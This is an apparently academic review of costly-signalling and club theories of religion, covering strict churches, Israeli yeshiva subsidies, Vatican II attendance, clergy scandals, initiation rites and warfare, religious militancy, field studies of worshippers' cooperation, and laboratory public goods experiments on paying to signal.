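Iannaccone applied his theory of religious clubs to American denominations in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). Members of stricter denominations attended more often, gave a larger share of their income and belonged to fewer outside groups. The extra giving came from the whole membership, not just a few large donors, as one would expect if strict churches had fewer free-riders.

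The sociologist Gerald Marwell replied with a comment called *We Still Don't Know if Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why* (1996). One difficulty is that strict churches demand attendance and giving, so high attendance may only show that members follow the rules, and calling it a benefit of those rules would be circular. Attendance figures also can't show whether members are more honest or helpful in matters that the rules don't cover.

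Iannaccone argued that strictness helps only up to a point. When a church prohibits something, it has to supply a substitute. A church that discourages outside friendships can offer friendships within the church. But if it forbids outside jobs, it has to find its members a living, which is feasible for a farming community like the Amish and for few others. Very strict entry rules also turn away people who contribute little at first but would later come to value the church and contribute more. This may be one reason even strict churches tolerate some free-riders.

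The right level of strictness also changes with the society around a church. A rule against higher education made little difference to a farming family in 1900 but could keep its descendants out of a career. A church that never relaxes such rules becomes stricter in effect, and one that relaxes them too readily loses whatever they achieved. Iannaccone suggested that the Catholic Church made both mistakes in the 1960s, when it gave up distinctive practices that its members cherished and kept the demands they most disliked.

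### Subsidies and sacrifice among ultra-Orthodox Jews

By 1996, 60% of ultra-Orthodox men in Israel aged 25 to 54 were studying full time in a yeshiva, up from 41% in 1980. A yeshiva teaches religious texts and no secular trade. Berman (1999), in *Subsidized Sacrifice*, reports that families with a father in yeshiva averaged 4.5 children at home and had 42% of the income of the average two-parent Israeli family.

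Full-time students could put off military service, and the army exempted them for good at 41, or at 35 if they had five children. This gave young men a reason to study, but many continued long after they were exempt. Piety doesn't obviously explain this either, because ultra-Orthodox men outside Israel, including followers of the same movements, rarely study full time past 25.

Berman's *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000) treats yeshiva attendance as a signal of commitment to a community whose members insure one another. Members lend money without interest, visit the sick, and help each other find jobs and spouses. A man who gives up years of wages to attend shows that he values belonging. State subsidies for membership create a problem because they also attract less committed people.

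In the earlier example of a group with a joining cost, membership was worth 10 to a cooperator and 4 to a visitor who cheated once, so a cost just above 4 kept visitors out and left members almost 6 ahead. If the state gives 3 to everyone who joins, membership is worth 13 to the cooperator and 7 to the visitor, and the group has to raise its cost to just above 7. Members still end up almost 6 ahead, and the whole subsidy has gone into greater sacrifice. If the state instead gave 3 to everyone, whether or not they joined, a visitor would still gain only 4 by joining, and the group could leave its cost unchanged. For much the same reason, Berman recommends replacing the subsidies with welfare programmes based on need.

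How much of the subsidy disappears depends on how the state pays it. If the state pays the same 3 in five instalments of 0.6, one per round of membership, a visitor who leaves after one round gets only 0.6. The group then has to raise its cost by only 0.6, and members keep most of the money.

Berman tested the effect of subsidies by comparing two groups of ultra-Orthodox Jews, the Sephardim, of Middle Eastern and North African origin, and the Ashkenazim, of European origin. In 1984, the Sephardim formed their own national party, Shas, which soon won large increases in funding for their schools and yeshivas. The share of Sephardi men in full-time study rose from 38% in the early 1980s to 53.9% in the mid-1990s. Among the Ashkenazim, whose funding grew less sharply, it rose from 46.8% to 54.4%. The average number of children per Sephardi woman rose by 2, from 4.57 to 6.57, while the Ashkenazi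 average rose by 0.71. Larger child allowances are unlikely to explain this, because Muslim families in Israel also received them and had fewer children over the same period.

The comparison is good evidence that subsidies changed behaviour but weaker evidence for signalling, since a stipend would lead more men to study even if nobody took studying as a sign of anything. Shas also attracted many voters who had not been ultra-Orthodox, so the Sephardi group of the mid-1990s may have contained different kinds of families. A sharper test would look at sacrifices the state did not pay for, such as stricter food or dress rules. Berman believes that prohibitions became stricter over the preceding generation, but his numbers are for study and births.

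The trend continued for at least another decade. Prospect's *An Orthodox challenge* reports that the share of ultra-Orthodox men aged 35 to 54 who were not employed rose from 21% in 1979 to two-thirds by 2008.

### Catholic attendance after the Second Vatican Council

Between 1962 and 1965, more than 2,200 Catholic bishops met in Rome to adapt Church doctrine to the modern world. After the meetings, known as Vatican II, priests said Mass in local languages instead of Latin, the Church recognised Protestant denominations as churches, and Catholics no longer had to eat fish on Fridays. Club theory suggests that a less demanding Church would attract fewer people, because the earlier practices had set Catholics apart and helped to keep them active.

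*Looking Backward* (Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone, 2025) reconstructs attendance before and after Vatican II from people's memories. Surveys in 1991, 1998, 2008 and 2018 asked some 200,000 people in 66 countries how often they and their parents went to services when the respondents were children. An 80-year-old who answered in 1991 was describing the early 1920s. The memories appear fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.93 where the researchers could compare them with surveys from the time.

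They then compared historically Catholic countries with all others, decade by decade. Monthly attendance followed similar paths in the two groups before 1965. Afterwards, it fell in the Catholic countries by about four percentage points per decade relative to the rest. The result was similar when they compared Catholic countries with only Protestant and Orthodox ones. In the Harvard Gazette's *Data bolsters theory about plunging Catholic Mass attendance* (2025), Barro puts the total at about 20 points between 1965 and 2010.

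Few people had expected major reforms, so Catholics probably didn't change their habits in advance. The timing therefore suggests that the cause was the Council, or something else that particularly affected Catholic countries from the late 1960s onwards. It doesn't show which of the Council's changes mattered.

Weekly attendance among American Catholics fell from 68% in 1966 to 52% in 1978 and then stayed level until at least 1984. One possible explanation, and the one that fits club theory, is that the Church removed costly practices. The sociologist and priest Andrew Greeley instead blamed a restriction that the Church kept. In 1968 Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on contraception, overruling a commission that wanted to relax it. On this account the Church was too strict and had also encouraged people to expect a change. A third possibility is that revising some supposedly eternal truths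 made the others look negotiable. The Church also had less to offer, since the number of American nuns fell by more than 30% between 1966 and 1980 and many Catholic schools closed.

Barro, Iannaccone and their colleagues think the decline after Vatican II is consistent with both Iannaccone's club theory and the Church's loss of its image of unchanging truth. But Vatican II is a poor test of the club theory, because the Church dropped some of the sacrifices it required of members, insisted on another and changed its teaching in the same few years.

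The same surveys cover countries where a hostile state made religion costly. The introduction of Communism reduced attendance by about 1.8 percentage points on average within ten years, and by 1990 attendance was usually much lower than when the Communists took power. In Poland, however, attendance stayed high while the Catholic Church was the centre of opposition to the government, and fell once that role ended. Costs that outsiders impose can thus drive people away from a church, but they may also make attendance a way to show which side one is on.

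After Communism ended, adult attendance at religious services did not recover consistently across the 16 formerly Communist countries in the sample. Removing a deterrent to attendance evidently doesn't bring back members who have lost the habit, or draw in their children who never acquired it.

### Scandals and hypocrisy

A scandal can weaken a church without any change in its rules. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing My Religion*, studied sexual abuse scandals involving Catholic clergy in the United States. They compared each area before and after its own scandal, and because the scandals became public at different times, they could separate the effect from the national decline in religion. Participation fell in the zip code where the scandal occurred and remained lower for years. Charitable giving also fell, by far more than the scandals directly cost the churches. Religious belief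 did not change noticeably.

If the clergy's conduct mainly affected how credible their teaching was, belief should have fallen along with attendance. The pattern looks more like a loss of trust in an organisation, with people who still believed in God giving it less time and money. Lawsuits may also have forced some parishes to cut services, which would reduce attendance even among people who still trusted their priest. And belief may change more slowly than attendance.

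Parents' conduct may have more influence on belief than a priest's. Lanman and Buhrmester (2017), in *Religious Actions Speak Louder than Words*, asked American adults how much the people who raised them had acted on their religion, for example by attending services or making sacrifices for it. Those who remembered more of this were more likely to believe in God, even after the researchers controlled for how much religious teaching they had received. Turpin and colleagues (2018), in *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, call conduct that contradicts a person's professed beliefs a credibility-undermining display. For example, a child who is told that Mass is essential but sees that the adults seldom go has some reason to conclude that they don't believe it.

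These findings support Henrich's account of how belief spreads, and they can hold even if the sacrifice keeps out no free-riders. But they depend on people's memories of their parents. Someone who has left a religion may remember their parents as less sincere than they were, and a believer may remember them as more sincere. Parents who practise what they preach probably also differ in other ways, such as how close they are to their children.

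### Costly rites and warfare

If costly rites help people trust one another, they should be most useful where betrayal is most dangerous. Someone who deserts a raiding party can get the others killed, and they may never be able to punish him. *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) gives the example of the Tsembaga of New Guinea, who danced and sacrificed pigs before going to war. The organisers could estimate their side's strength from how many people came and what they gave.

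Sosis, Kress and Boster (2007) looked for this pattern in ethnographic records of 60 small-scale societies. They compared the rites that men had to undergo, such as scarification, piercing, tattooing and tooth removal, with how often each society went to war. Rites were more numerous and more severe in societies that fought outsiders more often.

Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki note that such rites give the other men no material benefit. This can be an advantage in war, because a man who later changes sides can't use a scar on someone else's chest as he could a gift of food or weapons. Like a gang tattoo, a permanent mark may also make it harder for its wearer to join another group.

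The correlation between frequent war and painful rites has several possible explanations. Frequent war may lead societies to adopt the rites, or the rites may make men readier to fight. The rites may also test courage and tolerance of pain, which are useful in battle whether or not a man is loyal. Neighbouring societies often copy each other's customs and quarrels, so the 60 societies may provide fewer than 60 independent cases. But on any of these explanations, people in societies with these rites cooperated partly to kill people from other groups.

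### Religious groups and terrorism

Berman and Laitin (2008) applied the same idea to modern militant organisations in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*. They argued that the main obstacle to a large attack is the risk that a member will betray it. Several people have to know the plan, and any of them could sell it to the authorities, who will pay more to protect a more valuable target. If a member would lose benefits worth 10 by being expelled, he would refuse a bribe of 8 but might accept one of 12. Groups whose members would lose little by being expelled must therefore choose targets that aren't worth a large bribe.

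Religious groups that demand great sacrifices have two advantages in resisting bribery. Their demands have already turned away many people who would take a bribe. Many of these groups also run schools, clinics and charities in places where the government provides little, so members and their families depend on them. Members can't recover their past sacrifices whether or not they take a bribe, but they stand to lose these services if they do, which makes a bribe less tempting.

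Berman and Laitin compared militant groups in the Middle East and found that the ones providing social services, such as Hamas and Hezbollah, tended to carry out deadlier attacks. If their explanation is correct, a government could make such groups less dangerous by providing good services itself, without trying to change anyone's religious beliefs.

The comparison covers few organisations, and the ones that run clinics tend to be larger and richer. Foreign governments also fund and train some of them. These differences could explain their deadlier attacks without any reference to loyalty. The comparison also includes only groups that had already chosen violence. Many religious communities, such as the Amish, demand great sacrifices and provide generous mutual aid without attacking anyone. Berman and Laitin explain how a violent group becomes effective, but they need a separate explanation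 for why it is violent.

### What comparisons between groups leave open

Historical records overrepresent groups that lasted long enough to leave records, and communes that failed early because they asked too much of their members are the most likely to be missing. Suppose 100 demanding communes start up. Sixty ask too much and collapse within a few months, and the other forty last 25 years. Another 100 communes ask for little and last 12 years each. The demanding communes last about ten years on average, less than the easygoing ones. But a historian who finds no trace of the sixty failures will compare 25 years with 12 and conclude that heavy demands help communes survive.

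Even an accurate group-level correlation may reflect only who belongs to which group. For example, suppose eight people have $10 each, and four always contribute everything to a common pool while the other four always contribute nothing. They play the public goods game in two groups of four, with two contributors in each. Each pool of $20 doubles to $40 and is split equally, so contributors end with $10 and free-riders with $20. If one group then introduces a painful rite and all four contributors end up in that group, they finish with $20 each, and the free-riders in the other group finish with $10.

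The group with the rite now does twice as well as the other, though nobody has become more generous. The eight people have $120 in total with or without the rite, but the rite has also caused pain. The contributors gained at the expense of the free-riders. The total rises only if some people contribute more when they are among other contributors, and we cannot tell from group averages how much of the difference between the groups comes from this change in behavior.

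Outside changes are more informative than comparisons between groups that have always differed. Shas won its funding in a particular decade, and clergy scandals became public at different times in different places, so permanent differences between groups can't explain what followed. Both cases show that outside events can change how much people give to a religious group, but not whether the people who give most are also the most trustworthy. Testing that requires observing individual members of the same group, who make different sacrifices under the same rules.

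## Field studies of worshippers and the people around them

Northover, Quillien and colleagues (2024), in *Religious signaling and prosociality*, reviewed research on whether individual worshippers cooperate more than other people do, and whether others trust them more. They found fairly strong evidence that people trust worshippers from their own group more, but the evidence that worshippers deserve this trust was inconclusive.

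### Do worshippers cooperate more?

Members of an Israeli kibbutz traditionally share work and property. Some kibbutzim are religious and others secular, which makes them convenient to compare. In 2003 Richard Sosis and Bradley Ruffle published the results of a game they ran with members of both kinds. Two members of the same kibbutz, anonymous to each other, shared a pot of 100 shekels, and each privately claimed an amount. If the claims exceeded 100 shekels in total, neither player got anything. Otherwise both received what they had claimed, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them.

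If neither player claims anything, each gets 75 shekels. If one claims 50 and the other nothing, the remaining 50 grows to 75, so the first player gets 87.5 and the second 37.5. Claiming more therefore benefits a player at the partner's expense, as long as the total stays within 100.

On religious kibbutzim, men who went to synagogue more often claimed less in the game. The correlation was −0.18, so attendance accounted for about 3% of the variation in claims. Most of the effect came from men who went every day. The effect remained after Sosis and Ruffle controlled for how much players expected their partners to claim. That control matters because a player who expects a greedy partner may claim little just to keep the total under 100.

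Among religious women, attendance made no difference to cooperation. Men on religious kibbutzim take part in far more group prayer than women do, so Sosis and Ruffle suggested that ritual is linked to cooperation only when people perform it together. This fits signalling, because nobody can see a private observance. But it also fits the simpler idea that people grow attached to those they pray with every morning.

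Montserrat Soler (2012) studied Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion whose members worship at a centre called a terreiro. She asked 253 members about 11 kinds of practice, such as fasting, avoiding forbidden foods and wearing white on Fridays. Brusse and colleagues note that she left out practices that are themselves forms of cooperation, since including them would have made any correlation circular. Members who practised more reported doing more for others at their terreiro (β = 0.31, from 206 people). They also contributed more to a public goods game with fellow members (β = 0.22, from 199 people), meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in practice went with a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in contributions. The game is better evidence than the self-reports of helping, because someone who exaggerates their devotion may also exaggerate their helpfulness.

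Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues (2013) compared donations after two Hindu rituals in Mauritius, the Kavadi and a much milder one of prayer and singing. They paid 86 people for answering a short survey and then let them give some of the money anonymously to a local temple. Compared with people who had just prayed and sung, people who had just performed the Kavadi gave 0.73 standard deviations more, and people who had only watched it gave 1.20 standard deviations more. The difference between performers and watchers could easily be due to chance, but the study gave no sign that watchers were less generous.

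This is a large effect, and it is hard to explain with signalling theory. The watchers had borne none of the pain, so it can't have revealed a hidden generosity in them. Those who thought the ritual more painful also gave more (r = 0.36). Brusse and colleagues point out that if the signal is supposed to be less costly for committed people, the generous performers should have felt less pain. The results look more like the effect of a ritual that moves everyone present. A gift to the temple may also show support for an institution rather than a willingness to deal honestly with other people.

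Xygalatas and colleagues tested honesty more directly in 2018. Hindu players in Mauritius rolled a die 30 times to divide money between themselves and an anonymous Hindu from a distant village. Before each roll, the player silently chose who would get the money if a particular colour came up. Nobody could catch an individual lie, but over many rolls an honest player should keep about half the money. On average, players kept slightly more than half. Players who had performed the Kavadi more times kept less (β = −0.09), while frequent prayer and an annual pilgrimage made no detectable difference.

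Quentin Atkinson (2018) ran a similar game on the island of Tanna, in Vanuatu. People there cheated less if they prayed more often, but churchgoing made no difference. The practice that predicted honesty was therefore a private habit, rather than a public ordeal as in Mauritius.

In a 1992 study, John Orbell and colleagues had residents of Logan, Utah, play a prisoner's dilemma. Mormons who attended church more often cooperated more, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.27, but there was no such correlation among other residents or among people in Oregon. About three-quarters of Logan's population was Mormon, so the Mormon players probably assumed they were playing with other Mormons. They may have been loyal to their church rather than generous to everyone, although they might have treated outsiders equally well if they had played with any.

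### Do others trust them more?

Ruffle and Sosis (2010) asked more than 900 Israeli Jews to imagine leaving a wallet behind after an activity with strangers. Participants thought they were more likely to get it back after prayer than after a concert (by 0.84 standard deviations) or an exercise class (by 0.39). Secular participants also trusted the worshippers more, though not as much as religious participants did.

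In another study in Mauritius, John Shaver, Martin Lang and colleagues (2018) had Hindus and Christians divide money among ten men shown in photographs. A man of the participant's own ethnic background had about four times the odds of receiving something if he wore a symbol of the participant's religion, such as a cross or prayer ash. A cross costs very little. Participants may have assumed that its wearer also went to church, or they may have favoured people of their own religion.

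Judgements about imaginary strangers may not carry over to neighbours who have known each other for decades. The anthropologist Eleanor Power spent 20 months in two South Indian villages of Hindus and Christians, where most people rely on friends and relatives for loans, childcare and help finding work. Her team asked 782 adults, 97% of those in the villages, which of their neighbours were generous. People who worshipped at a temple or church every week had 1.83 times the odds of being named by a given neighbour. For someone who would otherwise have a 10% chance of being named, weekly worship would raise it to about 17%. Public acts such as walking on hot coals also improved a person's reputation, but less.

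In *Social support networks and religiosity in rural South India* (2017), Power examined whether this reputation brought any practical benefit. In her example of a 30-year-old woman and another woman of the same caste who shared one friend with her, the chance that the two relied on each other for support was 4.1%. It was 4.6% if the first woman worshipped regularly, 4.4% if she had performed one difficult public ritual in the past year, and 3.5% if a deity often possessed her. Among a hundred such neighbours, regular worship would add half a support relationship.

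In *Collective ritual and social support networks in rural South India*, Power (2018) then looked at whether people who take part in the same ritual support one another. She mapped the ties between 248 Hindus in one of the villages. Two people who both attended the monthly temple worship were about 1.3 times as likely to have a supportive tie as two people who did not. The figure was similar for pairs who had both fulfilled vows at the annual festival by piercing their cheeks or walking on coals. But only 28 villagers had done so, the result was of borderline significance (p = 0.07), and it weakened once Power accounted for each person's own religious acts. Worshippers were no less likely than other Hindus to rely on Catholics, so their closer ties did not replace ties to outsiders.

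Walking on the coals impressed observers no more than a monthly visit to the temple, so they were not judging rituals by their cost. One reason villagers gave Power was that a spectacular act brings prestige, so people suspect the performer of showing off, but nobody suspects this of someone who quietly turns up for worship.

In 2016, Northover and two colleagues tested whether observers trust a religious person more when his religion's rules are harder to follow. They described a Muslim student called Samir to non-Muslim Americans. In one version, he spent two hours a week on the bus to reach an expensive halal shop and made his lunch every evening. In another, a cheap halal shop was five minutes away and the campus sold halal food. Participants trusted him only slightly more when obeying the rules was difficult (by 0.10 standard deviations, and 0.15 in a repeat of the experiment), and both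 differences could have been due to chance. They clearly trusted him less if he broke the rules.

This doesn't refute signalling theory, which requires the cost to deter cheats but not to impress observers. Observers only need to have learned that people who keep the rules tend to be reliable. Their trust in a worshipper is therefore poor evidence that the cost deters cheats.

Worship may also bring material help. Daniel Chen (2010) studied Indonesian households around the financial crisis of the late 1990s and found that those hit hardest attended communal Qur'an study more. Four months later, households that had increased their attendance were 49% less likely to lack the money for the following week's necessities. The reduction was 23% for those whose attendance had stayed the same and 6% for those who never attended. Hardship did not increase attendance where banks or microfinance lenders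 offered credit. Chen interprets religious participation as a form of insurance. If so, a sudden increase in devotion may reflect a family's need for help as much as its commitment to helping others.

### Who gains little from the signal

The same sacrifice can bring quite different returns. In *Religiosity and gender bias structure social networks*, Ge, DongZhi and Mace (2024) studied a Tibetan farming village in western China, where men inherit the land and wives move to their husbands' homes. They asked 289 adults whom they would turn to for help, and recorded their daily devotions and any pilgrimages in the past five years. Some pilgrims had travelled thousands of kilometres, prostrating themselves every few steps.

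Villagers were more likely to turn to religious neighbours. A pilgrimage score one standard deviation higher raised the odds by 13.6%, and regular daily practice raised them by 17.1%. Men and women benefited about equally from daily practice. Pilgrimage seemed to benefit men more, although women had invested about as much in it. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference was only marginally significant and including it did not noticeably improve the statistical model.

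Ge and colleagues suggest that a pilgrimage also shows wealth, which men control in this village, and that neighbours may see women as looking after the family on the journey rather than as pilgrims. Requests for help are also an odd reward, since meeting them takes time and money. The argument that they are a benefit assumes that helpers gain prestige or get help in return. Villagers did strongly tend to name people who had also named them.

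Women gain more in some places than in others. *Religiosity is associated with greater size, kin density, and geographic dispersal* (2022) linked women's religiosity to larger social networks in Bangladesh.

Caste and connections made more difference in Power's villages. At one festival, villagers did not allow Dalits, the most oppressed castes, to perform certain rituals, so even committed Dalits could not send those signals. Power also describes two women who fell while crossing the hot coals. The first had few friends, and she lost standing after villagers took her fall as a sign that the goddess had rejected her because of her family's misconduct. The second had many friends, and she gained standing after villagers attributed her fall to her devotion.

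Marion Dumas, Jessica Barker and Power (2021) built a model of this in which well-connected people give up less to signal and gain more from it. Observers can then mistake popularity for quality, so an unreliable person with many allies can pass as reliable. People still give something up to signal, but much of what the signal shows is who was already popular.

### How insiders and outsiders see the cost

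Kundtová Klocová and colleagues tested Sosis's proposal that a ritual feels less costly to people who grew up with it. They questioned 369 people in Mauritius, about half of them Tamil Hindus and the rest Christians, who rarely take part in the Kavadi. The researchers showed some of them a photograph of a Kavadi participant with piercings and asked them to imagine doing the same. They asked the others to imagine hiking with a heavy backpack, in case Hindus and Christians differed in how they judged physical effort in general.

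| Judgement about taking part in the Kavadi | Tamils | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation would cost more than 4,000 rupees | 76% | 54% |
| It would not hurt, or only a little | 77% | 41% |
| It would help with money troubles (most common answer) | Certainly | Quite likely |
| It would make people trust me more (most common answer) | A little likely | Unlikely |
| More intense participation would bring more benefits (most common answer) | Not at all | Not at all |

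Tamils expected the ritual to involve less pain and effort than Christians did, as Sosis's proposal predicts, but they expected to spend more money on it. The two groups gave similar estimates of the preparation time. Their expectations about the hike differed much less, so they disagreed mostly about the ritual.

The answers about pain may not reflect what participants feel. Tamils regard showing pain during the Kavadi as a sign of insincerity or unworthiness, so participants have a reason to play it down. The researchers had also seen obvious suffering among younger participants. No such norm applies to money, and the committed group gave the higher estimate of the financial cost. The results therefore only partly support the claim that committed people see the cost as lower.

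Kundtová Klocová and colleagues think the difference lies in the benefits instead. Tamils listed more benefits, most often closeness to God and purification, and were more confident that the ritual would help with illness and money. An outsider who expects none of these benefits would gain only the members' cooperation, which may not be enough to justify the piercings.

This could keep unbelievers out, but it is less clear that it keeps cheats out. In the earlier worked example, a cost of 5 deterred a visitor who stood to gain 4 by cheating. Suppose a believer also expects a cure worth 6. A believer who plans to cheat then expects a net gain of 4 + 6 − 5 = 5 and takes part. The ritual then selects for belief, and for honesty only if believers are more honest than other people.

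The researchers had also expected Tamils to say that a more intense performance brings greater benefits, but the Tamils did not say this. One possible reason is that the photographs already showed as intense a performance as the mostly middle- and upper-class participants thought proper. The comparison with Christians is also a problem, because few Christians in Mauritius would consider joining the procession, while the free-riders the theory has to explain are half-hearted Tamils. The researchers recommend comparing people who share a culture but differ in whether they take part.

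LEVYNA, the Czech laboratory behind the study, has since announced three more studies with 1,341 participants, some of them Christians who copied out religious texts as a signal. The studies also support the idea that a signal is worth more to committed people.

### Costly initiation without religion

University fraternities often put newcomers through unpleasant initiations with no promise of divine reward. If cost alone created trust, it should do so there too. In 2018, John Shaver, Susan DiVietro, Martin Lang and Sosis studied fraternities and other secular clubs and reported their result in the title of their paper, *Costs do not explain trust among secular groups*. Similarly, among American communes, costly requirements predicted survival only in the religious ones.

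One possible explanation is consistent with the theory. All the members of a fraternity have passed the same initiation, so it can't show them which members are more committed, even if it put off some half-hearted applicants. With a weekly service, members choose each time whether to attend, and neighbours notice who stops coming.

Secular practices are sometimes associated with cooperation. In the kibbutz research, members of secular kibbutzim who ate more often in the communal dining hall were more cooperative in the game. But eating together requires little sacrifice, so the association seems more likely to reflect friendship, or sociable people choosing to eat together, than a signal of commitment.

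Secular self-denial can also earn trust. In a 2017 experiment by Northover and Adam Cohen, Americans trusted a vegetarian Hindu more if he refused meat than if he ate it (by 0.70 standard deviations), whether his reasons were religious or secular. As with Samir, people seem to have responded to whether he kept his own rules. That would be a sensible way to judge whether someone keeps promises, even if the rules aren't especially costly.

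### Other explanations for the same pattern

In *Costly Signaling as an Integral Part of the Systemic Approach to Religion*, Chvaja (2025) argues that many studies link costly ritual to cooperation but few are experiments, so they provide little evidence about what causes what. He concludes that religion only partly fits the signalling model from biology and economics. He adds that researchers know little about how costly signals interact with belief in the supernatural.

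Brusse and colleagues reach a similar judgement by looking at what each study measured. Signalling theory predicts that observers respond to the signal, that signallers are better partners, and that differences in costs or benefits explain why. Brusse and colleagues cite several studies in support of the first prediction, but of these only the kibbutz research also tested the second. In 2022 they knew of no data on how the perceived cost of a religious signal differs between committed and uncommitted people. The Mauritius study has since provided some, but it did not measure cooperation.

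Fear of divine punishment is one of at least four other processes that could link ritual with cooperation. The games give it some support, because players chose anonymously and had no reputation to protect. On Tanna, honesty was associated with private prayer, which is a poor signal but may well remind people that a god is watching.

Habit could also explain the kibbutz result, because a man who goes to synagogue every day gets a lot of practice putting a shared rule before his own convenience. Bonding would explain why group prayer predicted cooperation and private observance did not, and perhaps why people who only watched the Kavadi gave so much.

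Selection is harder to rule out. People who dislike sharing may leave a kibbutz, and those who stay may attend synagogue because they are sociable. In the Tibetan village, richer families went on more pilgrimages, and neighbours might turn to them for help because of their money. Ge and colleagues controlled for wealth, but only with the village head's three-level ranking. They also accept that popular people may find it easier to take part in rituals, in which case the friendships came first.

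A lottery avoids most of these problems. More Pakistanis applied for the 2006 pilgrimage to Mecca than could go, so the government drew lots. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer (2009) surveyed 1,605 of the applicants five to eight months after the pilgrimage. Winners and losers had been equally willing to go, so differences between them should reflect the journey. The pilgrims moved away from local customs such as amulets and visits to shrines, and towards practices that Muslims share worldwide. They were also more likely to say that non-Muslims are equal to Muslims.

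So a costly ritual can change the people who perform it, apart from any sorting. The survey measured attitudes and reported behaviour, but not whether pilgrims kept their promises or shared their money. It also can't separate the effect of the cost from the effect of spending time with Muslims from all over the world.

Chvaja's article is a commentary on *Religion Evolving*, a 2022 book by Benjamin Purzycki and Sosis that treats religious costs as honest signals of commitment. The two replied to commentators in *Religious Systems Evolving, 2, Response to Commentators* (2025), which discusses definitions, models of cognition and how to study the functions of cultural systems as they evolve. The causal question calls for studies in which researchers set the cost themselves, then observe who accepts it and how those people behave.

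## Laboratory experiments in which people pay to signal

### Who accepts a pointless cost

In a laboratory, researchers can measure how cooperative people are before offering them a signal, and then see who pays for it. Lang and colleagues first gave each Czech student 100 crowns for one round of the public goods game. They asked how much the student would contribute if the other three players gave an average of 0 crowns, 5 crowns, 10 crowns and so on up to 100. The answers affected real payments. Of the 372 students who went on to the next stage, 171 were cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 94 were selfish players, who tended to give little whatever the others did. The remaining 107 were tempted players, who matched low contributions but took advantage of high ones.

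The students then chose a group for a second game about a week later. The game had five rounds, and each student kept the same three partners and received a new 40 crowns every round. The instructions for both groups said that members should contribute as much as possible. Members of the signalling group also had to give up part of their 40 crowns before each round to demonstrate their intentions, while members of the ordinary group did not. The researchers randomly assigned whether the signalling group offered to each student cost 6 crowns a round (15%) or 1 crown (2.5%).

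| Type of player | Chose to signal at 6 crowns | Chose to signal at 1 crown |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted players | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish players | 32% | 61% |

The gap between cooperators and selfish players was 25 percentage points at the higher cost and 6 at the lower one. Signalling theory predicts a larger gap at the higher cost, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that the two gaps differed by chance.

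The sorting was far from complete. If similar mixes of students faced the two costs, selfish players made up about 17% of the high-cost signalling group and a third of the corresponding ordinary group. The high cost also deterred more than 40% of cooperators.

### Why the cheaper signal earned more

Of the 372 students, 284 played the second game. Most of the contribution and earnings figures below are converted from estimates that Lang and colleagues published.

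| Group | Average share of remaining money contributed | Chance of contributing nothing in a round | Earnings over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling, 6 crowns | 69% | 6% | 286 crowns |
| Ordinary, when signalling cost 6 | 40% | 25% | 287 crowns |
| Signalling, 1 crown | 60% | 8% | 313 crowns |
| Ordinary, when signalling cost 1 | 41% | 16% | 284 crowns |

Members of the high-cost signalling group contributed the largest share of what they had left after signalling, but they earned about the same as the students who never signalled. Each contributed crown becomes two, so a group's average earnings per round equal what its members had left plus what they contributed. The high-cost group had 34 crowns left and contributed 69% of them, so it earned about 57. The group that never signalled had 40 crowns and contributed 40% of them, so it earned 56. The low-cost signalling group had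 39 crowns left and contributed 60% of them, so it earned about 62.

After burning 6 crowns, members had to contribute about 65% of the rest to match the earnings of the ordinary group, and they contributed only slightly more than that. After burning 1 crown, they had to contribute about 45% of the rest, so they kept most of the benefit of better partners as profit.

Lang and colleagues suggest that a heavy cost might work better if members paid it only once, like an initiation. If students had burned 6 crowns only before the first round and still contributed 69%, they would have earned about 327 crowns, more than any group in the experiment. But a single loss of 6 crowns might have kept out fewer selfish players.

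Even with the recurring cost, free-riding in the high-cost signalling group would have been profitable. A player who contributed nothing would have earned about 69 crowns a round there and about 64 in the ordinary group, assuming the others did not respond by giving less. The cost therefore failed to meet the separation condition, yet two-thirds of selfish players stayed out of the high-cost group.

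One reason may be that selfish players and cooperators thought of the cost differently. When students explained their choice, 30% of selfish players called the 6-crown sacrifice a waste or something similar, compared with 14% of cooperators. When the sacrifice was 1 crown, selfish players were no more likely than cooperators to say so.

The sacrifice also costs free-riders more than cooperators. A free-rider who burns a crown loses all of it, while someone who would have put that crown into the pool loses only half a crown, because they would have got only half of it back. Burning the 6 crowns therefore cost a complete free-rider 6 crowns and a complete cooperator 3. This difference arises because players burn the same money they could contribute, so it would not apply to a ritual that involves pain or takes time.

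### Competition between teams

Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki repeated the choice in four online experiments with American adults, who played only one round. The final samples totalled 1,363 people. Players had $2, and joining the signalling group cost either 30 cents or 5 cents, the same percentages as in the Czech experiment. The researchers combined tempted and selfish players into one category, so "selfish" covers about half the players here.

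One experiment had no competition. In the others, each team of four faced another team, and the team with the larger pool took a quarter of the other team's pool. In one competitive experiment, players sacrificed money they could otherwise have contributed. In another, the sacrifice came out of a separate 30-cent bonus, so signallers still had the full $2 to contribute. In the last, the researchers assigned players to groups at random.

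The table shows how much signalling groups and ordinary groups contributed, and how signallers' earnings compared with those of the ordinary group under the same cost. The earnings come from 1,000 simulated groupings, because each player's earnings depended heavily on who else was in the team.

| Experiment | Signalling groups contributed | Ordinary groups contributed | Signallers' earnings, 30-cent cost | Signallers' earnings, 5-cent cost |
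|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 60% | 47% | 8% lower | 8% higher |
| Competition | 68% | 50% | 10% higher | 10% higher |
| Competition, cost taken from a bonus | 67% | 47% | 2% lower | 27% higher |
| Competition, players assigned to groups | 58% | 55% | 9% lower | 7% lower |

Whenever players could choose whether to signal, those who did contributed considerably more. Cooperators were also more likely than selfish players to signal in each of these experiments, although in the basic competition the difference could have been due to chance.

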